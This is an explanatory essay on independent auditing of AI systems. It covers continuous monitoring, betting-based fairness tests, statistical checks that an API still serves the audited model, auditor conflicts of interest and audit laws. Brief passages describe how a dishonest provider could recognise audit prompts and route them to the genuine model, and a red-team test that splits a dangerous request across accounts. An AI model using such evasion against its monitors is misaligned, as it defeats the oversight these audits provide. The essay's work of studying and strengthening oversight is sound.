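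Courts can use clear limits too. Jin and colleagues cite two federal cases, *United States v. Ortiz* and *United States v. Johnston*, in which judges excluded DNA software results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratories had validated. The judges could compare each sample with the validated range without assessing the whole program. This is a good argument for certificates, but only if they state such limits.

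Certificates work best for systems that rarely change. New York's laboratory published validations of STRmix version 2.4 in 2016 and version 2.7 in 2021, a pace that periodic assessment can match. Some AI products could be equally stable. For example, an employer could run a fixed copy of the hiring model on its own servers, with web search switched off and no second model. It could then compare the copy's hash and settings with those on the certificate. If they match and its applicants resemble those in the original tests, the findings should still hold in the third year.

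## How continuous inspection works

Most employers buy hiring models as an online service that the vendor can change at any time, so an auditor has to keep checking the system for the findings to stay accurate. In continuous inspection, an independent auditor collects evidence throughout the system's development and use, and revises the conclusion when the evidence changes.

Repeated certification leaves the periods between visits unchecked. A certification body that visits every March won't learn about a harmful change made in June until nine months later, and only if the change is still there.

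The company's own monitoring may run every second and cover more than any outsider could, but the company decides what to measure, what triggers an alarm and who hears about it. Brundage and colleagues consider even an internal audit team too close to the company to provide credible assurance on its own. An outside auditor can still use the company's monitoring, preferably after choosing some of the measurements, testing the alarms and arranging to receive alerts directly.

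### Three rhythms

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine each part of a company about as often as it changes.

| Rhythm | What it covers | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic review, once or twice a year | Governance, safety culture, security, incident response | Ask staff who can overrule a failed bias test |
| Review after an event | Training runs, releases, serious incidents | Repeat the paired tests when the vendor replaces the model |
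| Automated monitoring | The service's behaviour, its settings, patterns of use | Compare the health filter's cut-off with the audited value every hour |

The frequency of checks should reflect potential harm as well as the speed of change. A rarely changed setting may deserve hourly checks if a mistake in it would do great harm.

Reviews triggered by events work only if the auditor hears about the events. A vendor might describe a new model as a minor update, or might not know that something has changed. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), the version of Grok on the social network X ran with altered instructions three times in 2025, and its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the changes and a bad update for the third. Automated monitoring could alert an auditor to changes like these even if the company doesn't report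 them.

Monitoring also gives auditors something to investigate in the slower reviews. If an hourly check shows that the filter's cut-off has moved from 0.3 to 0.7, the auditor can retest the filter that week. At the next periodic review, the auditor can ask why one engineer could change the cut-off alone.

### Conclusions that lapse

For a finding to lapse when one of its stated conditions fails, someone has to track those conditions. In what Brundage and colleagues call live certification, the auditor keeps a current record of them. If one stops holding, the auditor suspends or downgrades the finding until someone reviews the change.

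Changing the health filter's cut-off, for example, would suspend the finding about health references but not the one about women's selection rate. The auditor would then retest the filter and restore, revise or withdraw the suspended finding. The suspension alone would not be evidence that the filter is failing.

Other industries have similar rules. In aviation, for example, an organisation that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements must apply to amend its approval. But AI systems change far more often, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on which changes should trigger a new review. If every edit triggers one, the certificate for a product that changes daily will be suspended most of the time.

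Limiting the size of each change would not solve this. Suppose the ratio of women's selection rate to men's starts at 90%, and a dozen updates each lower it by one percentage point. No single update looks important, but together they lower the ratio to 78%, below the required 80%. The auditor therefore needs to compare each new version with the one originally audited as well as with the previous one.

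### How long a harmful change lasts

Suppose a harmful change is equally likely to happen on any day and stays in place until an audit finds it. On average it will happen halfway between two audits, so it will stay in place for six months if audits are yearly and about two weeks if they are monthly. If the vendor scores 2,000 applicants a month, the change will be in place for an average of 12,000 applicants with yearly audits and about 1,000 with monthly ones.

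Audits also miss things. If audits take place every *T* months and each has an independent probability *p* of finding the fault, the average delay is

delay = T × (1/p − 1/2)

A yearly audit that finds 95% of faults takes an average of 6.6 months to detect a fault, while a quick monthly check that finds only half of them takes 1.5 months. The monthly figure holds only if each check has a fresh chance of finding faults that earlier checks missed. A check will keep missing any fault that its test cases never touch, so frequent checks cannot replace the occasional deeper review.

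Some faults also appear and disappear between audits. A fault that lasts two weeks has about a 4% chance of coinciding with a yearly audit and a 46% chance with a monthly one. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of bugs that degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude in 2025. They went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one model.

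### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

An ordinary 5% significance test wrongly flags a fair system 5% of the time. If an auditor repeats the test every month, the probability of at least one false flag grows with each test.

Medical researchers faced this problem when they checked the results of clinical trials before the trials had finished. If they retest all the data each time they add new patients, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14% after five tests and 19% after ten, according to *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*. The chance rises to 53% after 1,000 tests, and with enough tests a false alarm is certain. An auditor who tests only each month's new data has a higher chance of a false alarm, 23% after five tests and 40% after ten.

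The traditional remedy is a stricter threshold. For ten looks, a threshold of 1.07% at each brings the overall false alarm rate back to 5%, according to James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. Researchers must decide in advance how many times they will look, which an auditor cannot do when planning to watch a hiring system for as long as it is in use.

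### Betting that the system is unfair

Sequential tests let the auditor check the evidence after every new result and stop at any time. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) describes one such test as a game in which a sceptic bets imaginary money that a system is unfair.

Suppose the auditor draws one man and one woman at random from each day's applicants to the same vacancy. Let *M* be 1 if the model shortlists the man and 0 if it does not, and let *W* be the same for the woman. The sceptic starts with a wealth of 1, and after each pair the wealth becomes

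new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ(M − W))

The sceptic must choose a bet, λ, between −1 and 1 before seeing the pair. A positive bet gains when the model shortlists only the man, and a negative bet gains when it shortlists only the woman. The auditor concludes that the system is unfair if the wealth ever reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted false alarm rate. For a rate of 5%, the wealth must reach 20.

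With a constant bet of 0.5, the first five pairs might go like this:

| Pair | Shortlisted | Calculation | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man only | 1 × 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Both | 1.5 × 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | Woman only | 1.5 × 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | Man only | 0.75 × 1.5 | 1.125 |
| 5 | Neither | 1.125 × 1 | 1.125 |

Suppose the model shortlists only the man in each of the next eight pairs. After seven pairs the wealth is 19.2, just short of the target. The eighth raises it to 28.8, and the auditor stops.

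If the system is fair, the two kinds of split are equally likely, so the sceptic's wealth is as likely to be multiplied by 1.5 as by 0.5. The average multiplier is 1, whatever the sceptic bets. Imagine 1,000 sceptics who each start with $1, bet against a fair system and stop if they reach $20. Their expected total stays at $1,000. If more than 50 of them reached $20 on average, the winners' expected total alone would exceed $1,000, and the others could not offset it because nobody's wealth can fall below zero. So on average at most 5% of them ever reach $20, however long they play. This result, known as Ville's inequality, lets the auditor check the wealth after every pair without raising the false alarm rate above 5%.

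A bad bet cannot cause extra false alarms, but it can prevent the auditor from detecting real unfairness. If the model selects 40% of men and 30% of women, it shortlists only the man in 28% of random pairs and only the woman in 18%. A constant bet of 0.5 then shrinks the auditor's wealth over time, because each loss halves it and each win adds only half. The best constant bet, about 0.22, reaches the target after roughly 270 pairs. Since the auditor does not know the best bet in advance, Chugg and colleagues use a rule that starts with a bet of zero and adjusts it after each result. Detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many pairs.

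If the criteria permit a gap of five percentage points, the auditor subtracts 0.05 from the difference before calculating the payoff. To test for bias in either direction, the sceptic divides the money between two games, and each half must grow 40-fold.

Chugg and colleagues compared betting with repeated conventional tests on credit, census and insurance data. In one experiment, they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. Conventional tests without a correction produced very many false alarms. Corrected tests were slower than betting and still sometimes exceeded the permitted false alarm rate. But the betting test is not guaranteed to detect temporary unfairness.

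The problem of repeated testing returns when a vendor has 100 customers. An auditor who runs a separate 5% test for each customer can expect up to five false alarms even if every customer's system is fair. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) extends the betting method to many streams of data. A simple version would start each customer's game with one cent and track the total. If only one customer's system is unfair, its cent must grow about 2,000-fold to bring the total to $20, which takes about two and a half times as long as growing 20-fold.

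### Checking which model is answering

An auditor of an online service also needs to know whether the service still runs the audited model. Cryptographic proofs and hardware attestation could establish this, but only with the company's help. Statistical tests require only the service's answers. The auditor collects a set of answers during the audit, asks the same questions later, and looks for differences larger than the model's normal variation.

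Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed an early test of this kind. They collected about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, both from a service and from a reference copy of the model. They scored the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both had the same character, and calculated

D = S(reference) + S(service) − 2 × S(across)

The first two terms are the average similarity within each set of answers, and the last is the average similarity between the sets. If both sets come from the same model, *D* should be close to zero. In laboratory trials that compared whole tokens instead of characters, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as storing the weights less precisely to save money.

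In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of the published weights. Some differed as much as another model would. Lower precision or different settings could also explain a difference, so the results did not prove that anyone had swapped the model.

Each of those audits cost less than a dollar, but repeating them hourly would be expensive. Chauvin and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a version of the test would cost $146 a year for one model at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with 14 cents for their own method. Their method sends a service the single letter "x" and records the probabilities it reports for the first token of its answer. They ran it every hour for more than four months on 189 endpoints, the addresses through which companies offer their models, and found 37 suspected changes. None was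 confirmed, because two providers declined to discuss the changes and two did not reply. The method works only where a service reports probabilities, and 23% of the endpoints they could reach on a large gateway did.

The 2026 method from Chauvin and colleagues needs only the text of the answers. It uses prompts for which two possible first words are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change in the model's weights can break the tie. Suppose an auditor asks five such prompts three times each, and the model has been choosing each word half the time. If the model hasn't changed, it will repeat the same word all three times on every prompt in only about one of 1,024 checks. Hourly checks would still produce eight or nine of these false alarms a year, so Chauvin and colleagues counted only changes that lasted at least four days.

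Researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found changes at eight. One change matched a public notice from the company Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another. Hourly monitoring would cost an average of 52 cents per endpoint per year.

A provider could also save money by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) tests for this by calculating how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. It first adjusts for settings that affect all the answers, then counts the answers that are still unusually surprising. On 26 apparently honest endpoints, its false alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When about 20 of 200 requests went to another model, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting the substitution in 13 of 16 trials. Adapted versions of two older tests, including the one by Gao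 and colleagues, detected nothing under comparable conditions. But *API-TAIL* failed completely in one trial, where the substitute was an older release of the same model. It also requires the advertised model's weights, so an outsider cannot use it on a closed model.

For closed models, resellers can be checked by comparing their responses with those of the official service. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. It found unexpected differences at seven of the ten that undercut the official price and two of the ten that did not. When 35 combinations of reseller and model were retested 11 to 18 days later, the result changed for seven. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) checked 24 endpoints at three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed an identity test. An employer that buys a certified model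 through a reseller therefore can't assume that the certificate applies to the answers it receives, and one successful check is weak evidence that the reseller would pass again a month later.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognise specially constructed test prompts and send them to the advertised model, while sending everything else to a cheaper one. The cheapest tests, such as sending a lone "x" every hour, are among the easiest to cheat because they are easy to recognise. Prompts that resemble ordinary requests are safer, but *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites research that found software-only tests unreliable against subtle substitution. These tests also do not show whether a change is harmful, so they are most useful as a cheap way to decide when to investigate.

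### Inspectors who stay on site

In some industries, human inspectors work on the premises. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s and has at least two at each plant. They visit control rooms, read operators' logbooks and watch operators at work every day.

A resident inspector can notice things that staff might tidy up before a scheduled visit, and can compare a log entry with what happened that morning. In its manual for nuclear fuel sites, the NRC (2026) also tells residents to work some of their hours at night, on weekends and during shutdowns. The benefit of having residents is hard to measure because nobody knows what would have happened at the same site without them.

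People who work together for years may also become reluctant to criticise one another. The NRC (2022) discouraged residents from joining social activities with plant employees, required them to disclose existing relationships, and limited them to seven years at one plant. Residents at fuel sites must also spend at least a week each year inspecting somewhere else, which gives them something to compare their own site with.

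The drawback of moving inspectors regularly is that each newcomer needs time to learn how a site works. In a 1997 paper, the NRC weighed objectivity against continuity of expertise when its resident inspectors had become less experienced and more of them were leaving. In June 2026 it raised the limit on an inspector's stay at fuel sites from seven years to ten, according to its *Change Notice 26-028* (2026).

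The presence of inspectors is also a poor measure of how much inspection takes place. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* describes changes adopted or proposed in 2025 and 2026 that cut baseline inspection hours at reactors by 38%. The agency still expects to keep at least two resident inspectors at every operating reactor, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Nor does having inspectors on site guarantee that they will recognise a danger or act on it. The largest US banks have government examiners on their premises, and had them before the 2008 financial crisis.

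The closest equivalent in AI is Apollo Research's team at OpenAI, which is due to stay for four months. The short stay limits the chance that friendships will affect the team's judgement, but it also leaves little time to learn how the company works. At fuel sites, just the handover from one NRC resident inspector to the next typically takes about three months. Rotation is also harder in AI because an inspector who moves to a rival developer brings knowledge of the first developer's secrets.

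### Cost, privacy, alarms and missing logs

Automated checks can cost almost nothing, but people have to investigate what they find. The endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues monitored in 2025 averaged 0.86 suspected changes each a year. At that rate, a vendor with 20 endpoints would need about 17 investigations a year. Broader automated tests cost more. Chauvin and colleagues mention a volunteer project that ran a set of standard tests on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A frontier developer could easily afford that, but continuous auditing at the highest assurance level would cost an estimated several million dollars a year.

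Too many alarms can make monitoring useless, because people stop investigating them. A test with a 5% false-positive rate, run every hour, would produce about 438 false alarms a year at a single endpoint and nearly 83,000 at 189 endpoints. Chauvin and colleagues avoided this by reporting a change only when their measure rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also passed a fixed minimum, so smaller changes go unreported.

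Another way to reduce false alarms is to have the computer repeat the test with new prompts before it alerts anyone. If each test has an independent 1% false alarm rate, both will give a false alarm about once in 10,000 checks, or slightly less than once a year with hourly monitoring. Requiring both tests to agree also makes real changes easier to miss. If each test catches 90% of them, the pair catches only 81%.

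Privacy is a stronger objection when auditors monitor real use instead of sending their own prompts. Job applications contain sensitive information, and people tell chatbots things they would not tell an auditor. But an auditor can often manage with much less data. For each pair, the betting test needs only a record of whether the model favoured the man, the woman or neither. The company could calculate these results on its own servers, and the auditor could check a random sample against the full records on site. An auditor who receives only these results, though, won't notice other problems, such as the model rejecting everyone over 50.

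Monitoring also misses whatever the company does not record. If the hiring system fails to log applications that time out, the selection rates will exclude those applicants. To check the log for omissions, the auditor can submit test applications through the ordinary website and see whether each one appears. If the system omits 5% of applications at random, 60 test applications have about a 95% chance of revealing the omission. This works only if the company cannot recognise the test applications.

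Some activity leaves no trace in the system's answers or the usual logs. Wu and colleagues point out that a reseller can store users' conversations while returning good answers. A recruiter can ignore the model's shortlist and choose someone by phone. To detect such activity, an auditor has to talk to staff and applicants or be present when it happens.

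## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

Even an auditor with full access may hesitate to report problems if the company can hire someone else next year. The six companies that promised the White House to have outside auditors by the end of December 2026 will hire those auditors themselves. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord behind this promise does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and might gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points open.

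### The conflict-of-interest argument

The argument against letting companies hire their own auditors has three premises:

1. The auditee chooses the auditor and pays the bill.
2. The auditor wants this client, and others like it, to hire it again.
3. People who rely on the report cannot tell good audit work from bad.

If all three hold, lenient auditors win more business than strict ones, and too many reports are favourable. An auditor of the hiring model could write a favourable report without lying, by leaving the career-gap filter out of the audit or too readily accepting the company's excuse for a bad result.

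Even an unpaid auditor can partly depend on the developer, because the developer still decides who gets access. Brundage and colleagues warn that outside evaluators may avoid findings that could lose them access to future models. METR acknowledged a similar pressure in its unpaid investigation at OpenAI.

The usual reply to the second premise is that auditors need a good reputation. If an auditor passes everyone, its reports become worthless and clients stop paying for them. Credit rating agencies also depend on their reputations, but *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

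Lawsuits and professional discipline can also punish lenient auditors, but only if someone discovers the bad audit. An accounting fraud usually comes to light when the company runs out of money. If an auditor wrongly reports that a model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, years may pass without anything exposing the mistake.

The third premise is weaker when readers can repeat the test themselves. The client may also want the truth. For example, a company that hires people to attack its network wants them to find the weaknesses before criminals do. The conflict is strongest when the company needs the report to persuade someone else.

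Price competition makes the problem worse. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor asks for rules to keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. The best evidence of this undercutting comes from factories in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for highly polluting plants. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the plant and the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for inaccurate reports. No audit firm could examine the same plant for more than three years in a row.

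Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Properly auditing a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to have this kind of audit, and randomly placed 233 of them in a treatment group. The new system had four parts:

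- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

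The other 240 plants went on hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also checked a sample of these plants, without warning the auditors.

Under the old system, auditors hired by the plants reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, with 73% in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found 59% of plants above the limit and only 19% in that band. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors were inventing figures that would pass without attracting attention.

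Across eight air and water pollutants, auditors hired by the plants reported that 85% of readings were within the limits, when the true figure was 56%. The new system cut this 29-point exaggeration by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so differences in honesty between firms cannot explain the result.

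Plants in the treatment group also began to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group. The reduction seems to have come mainly from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The size of the average effect depends on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations.

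Because Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution in the treatment group jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers did not randomise that change. The changes probably also depended on one another. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with repeat checks.

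The experiment supports the conflict-of-interest argument in at least one market. It also shows that certification, a limit on years with one client and the threat of losing a licence were not enough to stop auditors from inventing figures.

### What carries over to AI

Repeat checks work well for pollution because the second team can measure the same substance at the same outlet. AI auditors can also repeat each other's tests if the developer keeps a fixed copy of the model. If one auditor reports that a hiring model selects women at 90% of the rate for men, a second can run the same kind of test on the same version with new applications. If the results differ by more than sampling error can explain, somebody made a mistake or changed something.

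No instrument can check an auditor's judgement that a safety case is convincing or that a catastrophe is very unlikely. A second auditor could examine the same evidence without seeing the first one's conclusion, and Brundage and colleagues suggest tracking how often auditors agree. But two auditors can agree and both be wrong, especially if they trained at the same few organisations. Paying auditors a bonus for agreeing would be risky because it would reward them for guessing what their colleagues will say.

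Assigning auditors at random is also harder in AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and all of them could measure the same pollutants. Frontier AI has far fewer auditors, and an organisation that tests models for deception cannot replace one that studies biological weapons.

The plants in Gujarat had a strong reason to care about accurate reports, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them in the year before the study. An honest AI audit will change less if nobody with power over the developer acts on it.

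### Changing who pays and who chooses

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to payment by the audited company, including funding from insurers, pools run by regulators, business customers or an industry levy. They endorse none of these because there is little evidence about how well each would work, but in January 2026 they called for progress on alternatives by the end of the year. Under the White House pledges, the audited company still pays.

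A levy could be small. At a rate of 0.01%, a developer with revenue of $10 billion would pay $1 million, roughly the lowest estimate for the cost of an audit at the second assurance level. But paying auditors from a pool achieves little if the developer still chooses the auditor, because a lenient auditor would still get more work. A regulator could choose instead, if it knew enough about each auditor's skills and could resist lobbying by developers.

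Insurers have good reason to want accurate audits, because they pay claims when they underestimate a risk. Miles Brundage expects insurers and large customers to push developers towards audits even without a law, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. One insurer, the AI Underwriting Company, already has its own standard for AI agents. Desai reports that the company has joined with the American accountants' professional body to combine certification under this standard with an established type of security audit, and to retest the agents every quarter.

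However, an insurer's financial interest in safety ends at its policy limit. If the policy pays at most $100 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether an accident costs $1 billion or $10 billion. Some insurers exclude harm from AI altogether. Insurance therefore does more to discourage common, moderate losses than catastrophes.

If developers keep paying their auditors, stricter rules can still limit the conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors own no shares in the developer, that audit firms keep consulting separate from auditing, and that people moving between the two sides observe a cooling-off period. They also recommend standard contracts, so that developers cannot shop around for lenient terms.

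Another of their rules would stop auditors from depending too heavily on one client. Other professions often cap the share of a firm's annual fees that can come from one client at 10% or 15%. A firm that audited only the six companies in the White House agreement, for equal fees, would get about 17% from each, above either limit. It would need other clients or a looser rule.

Cooling-off periods can also exclude people with needed expertise, because many people who understand frontier models have recently worked for a developer or still own its shares. Brundage and colleagues suggest that former employees could advise on narrow technical questions without leading an audit. This arrangement gives up some expertise for objectivity, as do limits on how long nuclear inspectors stay at one plant.

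### Inspecting the auditors

Accreditation can establish that auditors are competent, but somebody also has to check their work. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States. It inspects the largest firms every year and the smaller ones at least every three years, and publishes the results.

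PCAOB inspectors review a sample of a firm's audits to check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. The table shows the share of inspected audits that failed this check. The figures come from two Thomson Reuters articles, *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (2025) and *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). The "Big Four" are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC.

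| Year of inspection | Big Four | All inspected firms |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% | 29% |
| 2021 | 16% | 34% |
| 2022 | 26% | 40% |
| 2023 | 26% | 46% |
| 2024 | 20% | 39% |

Inspectors choose most of the audits they examine because they look risky, so the rates for all audits are probably lower. A failed audit also does not mean the company's accounts were wrong. Still, in 2023 the inspectors found too little evidence behind a quarter of the Big Four opinions they examined, even though these firms had reputations to protect, faced lawsuits and worked under detailed professional rules. Among eight mid-sized firms, the figure was about half in the 2024 inspections, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025). Investors could not have learned this from the audit reports, which is good evidence for the third premise. The figures support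 the second less strongly, because overworked auditors also gather too little evidence.

In the PCAOB's 2025 inspections, the Big Four's failure rate fell to 8%. EY's rate fell from 28% to 5%, which the firm attributes to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*). BDO and Grant Thornton, the next two firms, also improved but still failed in about a third of inspected audits.

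CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) questions whether the audits improved so much, and puts the odds that chance explains the Big Four's fall at 1 in 14,000. In the previous 18 months or so, the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut the PCAOB's budget and staff. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision.

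The blog post speculates that some firms persuaded the new board to delete findings. The dates of the four reports were spread over nine weeks, whereas all four had the same date a year earlier. That spread would be consistent with the board reconsidering some of the reports. Because the law keeps the inspection process confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether the audits improved, the inspectors chose easier cases or the board became more lenient. As a result, the board that checks the auditors now has a credibility problem too.

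Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, with the power to set standards, inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They propose that several governments appoint and remove its board members, that its funding come from varied sources, and that many of its members come from outside the AI and auditing industries. The PCAOB's recent history is a strong argument for sharing control of the board among several governments, even though they may take years to agree on one body. Publishing the inspectors' draft findings beside the final ones would also help by showing readers what the board had removed.

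### Auditors nobody invited

The first two premises don't apply to researchers and journalists who test a system without permission, because the company neither chose nor pays them. ProPublica did not need Northpointe's approval to analyse COMPAS, and no company could have stopped *Gender Shades* by hiring a friendlier auditor. Uninvited auditors have their own bias, because a serious fault makes a better article than a clean result. Publishing the data and methods, as ProPublica did, lets other people check for that bias.

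Outside researchers' legal position has improved a little since Sandvig and colleagues worried about US computer-crime law in 2014. In 2020, in a case brought by Sandvig and other researchers, a federal court ruled that breaking a website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under that law. A company can still sue for breach of contract or close the researcher's account. In 2021 Facebook closed the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political advertisements from volunteers.

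Safety testing carries a greater risk of this kind because the tests can look like attacks. For example, a researcher might test whether a developer would notice someone splitting a dangerous request into harmless-looking pieces and sending them from five accounts. The researcher would have to behave like an attacker and probably break the terms of use. Asking permission first would spoil the test, because the developer might treat those accounts differently.

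A safe harbour is a promise, by a company or in law, not to punish researchers who test a system in good faith and follow agreed rules. Brundage and colleagues want this protection to depend on good practice and to leave victims with someone to hold liable. For example, it could cover someone who reports a flaw privately but not someone who uses it to steal customers' data. The researcher in the five-account test could file the plan beforehand with an independent body, which could later confirm that the test was genuine.

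So far, companies have done more to help evaluators they know than to protect those they don't. OpenAI has published extracts from its agreements with outside testers. Brundage reports in *The Launch of AVERI* that five companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab) offered free use of their models to AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI auditing. Free use makes testing cheaper, but the company decides who gets it. Many software companies also pay strangers who report security flaws, though these schemes generally cover only the kinds of testing listed in their rules.

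### Who can do the work now

At the end of 2025, probably only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI, according to Brundage and colleagues. The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, METR had between 21 and 50 people, and Apollo Research had about 15 to 20. The six people Apollo is sending to OpenAI would have been at least 30% of its staff then. Eight organisations, including METR, RAND and SecureBio, formed the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on common standards. The forum's first standard forbids payment that depends on the result and requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence on a developer.

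Accounting and security firms could supply many more people for AI audits. Desai argues that these firms know how to examine controls and evidence and that specialist evaluators understand how models behave, but that neither kind of experience qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. Mixed teams are the obvious answer, but they still need specialists, who are scarce. If many developers need audits by the same deadline, some auditors will be tempted to do quick, shallow ones.

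Most specialist organisations depend on donations, payments from developers or both. AVERI, which does not plan to become a large-scale auditor, shows how hard it is to avoid financial ties to the industry. It had raised $7.5 million by its launch in January 2026, according to The Decoder. Miles Brundage, a co-founder who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, says that no donor provided most of its funding. The donors include current and former employees of frontier developers, whose shares may lose value if an audit goes badly, and the AI Underwriting Company, which could gain business if audits become a condition of insurance.

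## Legal duties to be audited and their results

For most of the audits described so far, either the company agreed to be audited or an outsider went ahead without asking. A few laws now require audits. The table compares these laws with other arrangements for frontier developers, most of which involve outsiders but don't require a full audit.

| Rule | What outsiders examine | Criteria | Who chooses them | Who sees the results | If the company fails |
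|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | A hiring tool's results for each group | A set calculation, with no pass mark | Employer or vendor | The public sees a summary | Fines of up to $1,500 per violation, but none for a poor result |
| EU Digital Services Act | A large platform's compliance | The Act and any codes the platform has joined | Platform | Regulators see everything; the public sees an edited version | The platform must fix the problem or explain why not; fines of up to 6% of turnover for breaches |
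| Illinois's SB 315, from 2028 | A frontier developer's compliance and internal controls | Part of the Act and the developer's own framework | Developer | Regulators and the public see a redacted version | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million, for breaches |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No audit required | None | Developer, if it uses outsiders | The public learns how far outsiders were involved | Fines for breaking the law's other rules |
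| EU code of practice | The riskiest general-purpose models | The developer's safety framework | Developer | The EU's AI Office | Fines under the AI Act |
| White House accord | Internal safety controls | Not defined | Developer | A committee of the board | Nothing specified |

### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, has the longest record of the laws requiring AI audits. It bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

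The auditor must calculate impact ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, comparing each group's selection rate with that of the group selected most often. The combinations can reveal disparities that don't appear in the separate ratios. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply, and the tool selects 30 white men, 50 white women, 50 Black men and 30 Black women. Men and women both have a selection rate of 40%, and so do white and Black applicants, so every separate ratio is 1. But Black women are selected at 0.6 times the rate of Black men.

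Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can miss a large difference among the highest scorers. If 100 of 200 men and 100 of 200 women score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is 1. If an employer interviews only the 40 highest scorers, they could still be 30 men and 10 women, a ratio of 0.33.

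Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other anti-discrimination laws would still apply. The required calculation also leaves out age and disability and does not test whether high scorers do the job well.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. Only 18 employers had posted audit reports, and 13 had posted notices about their tools.

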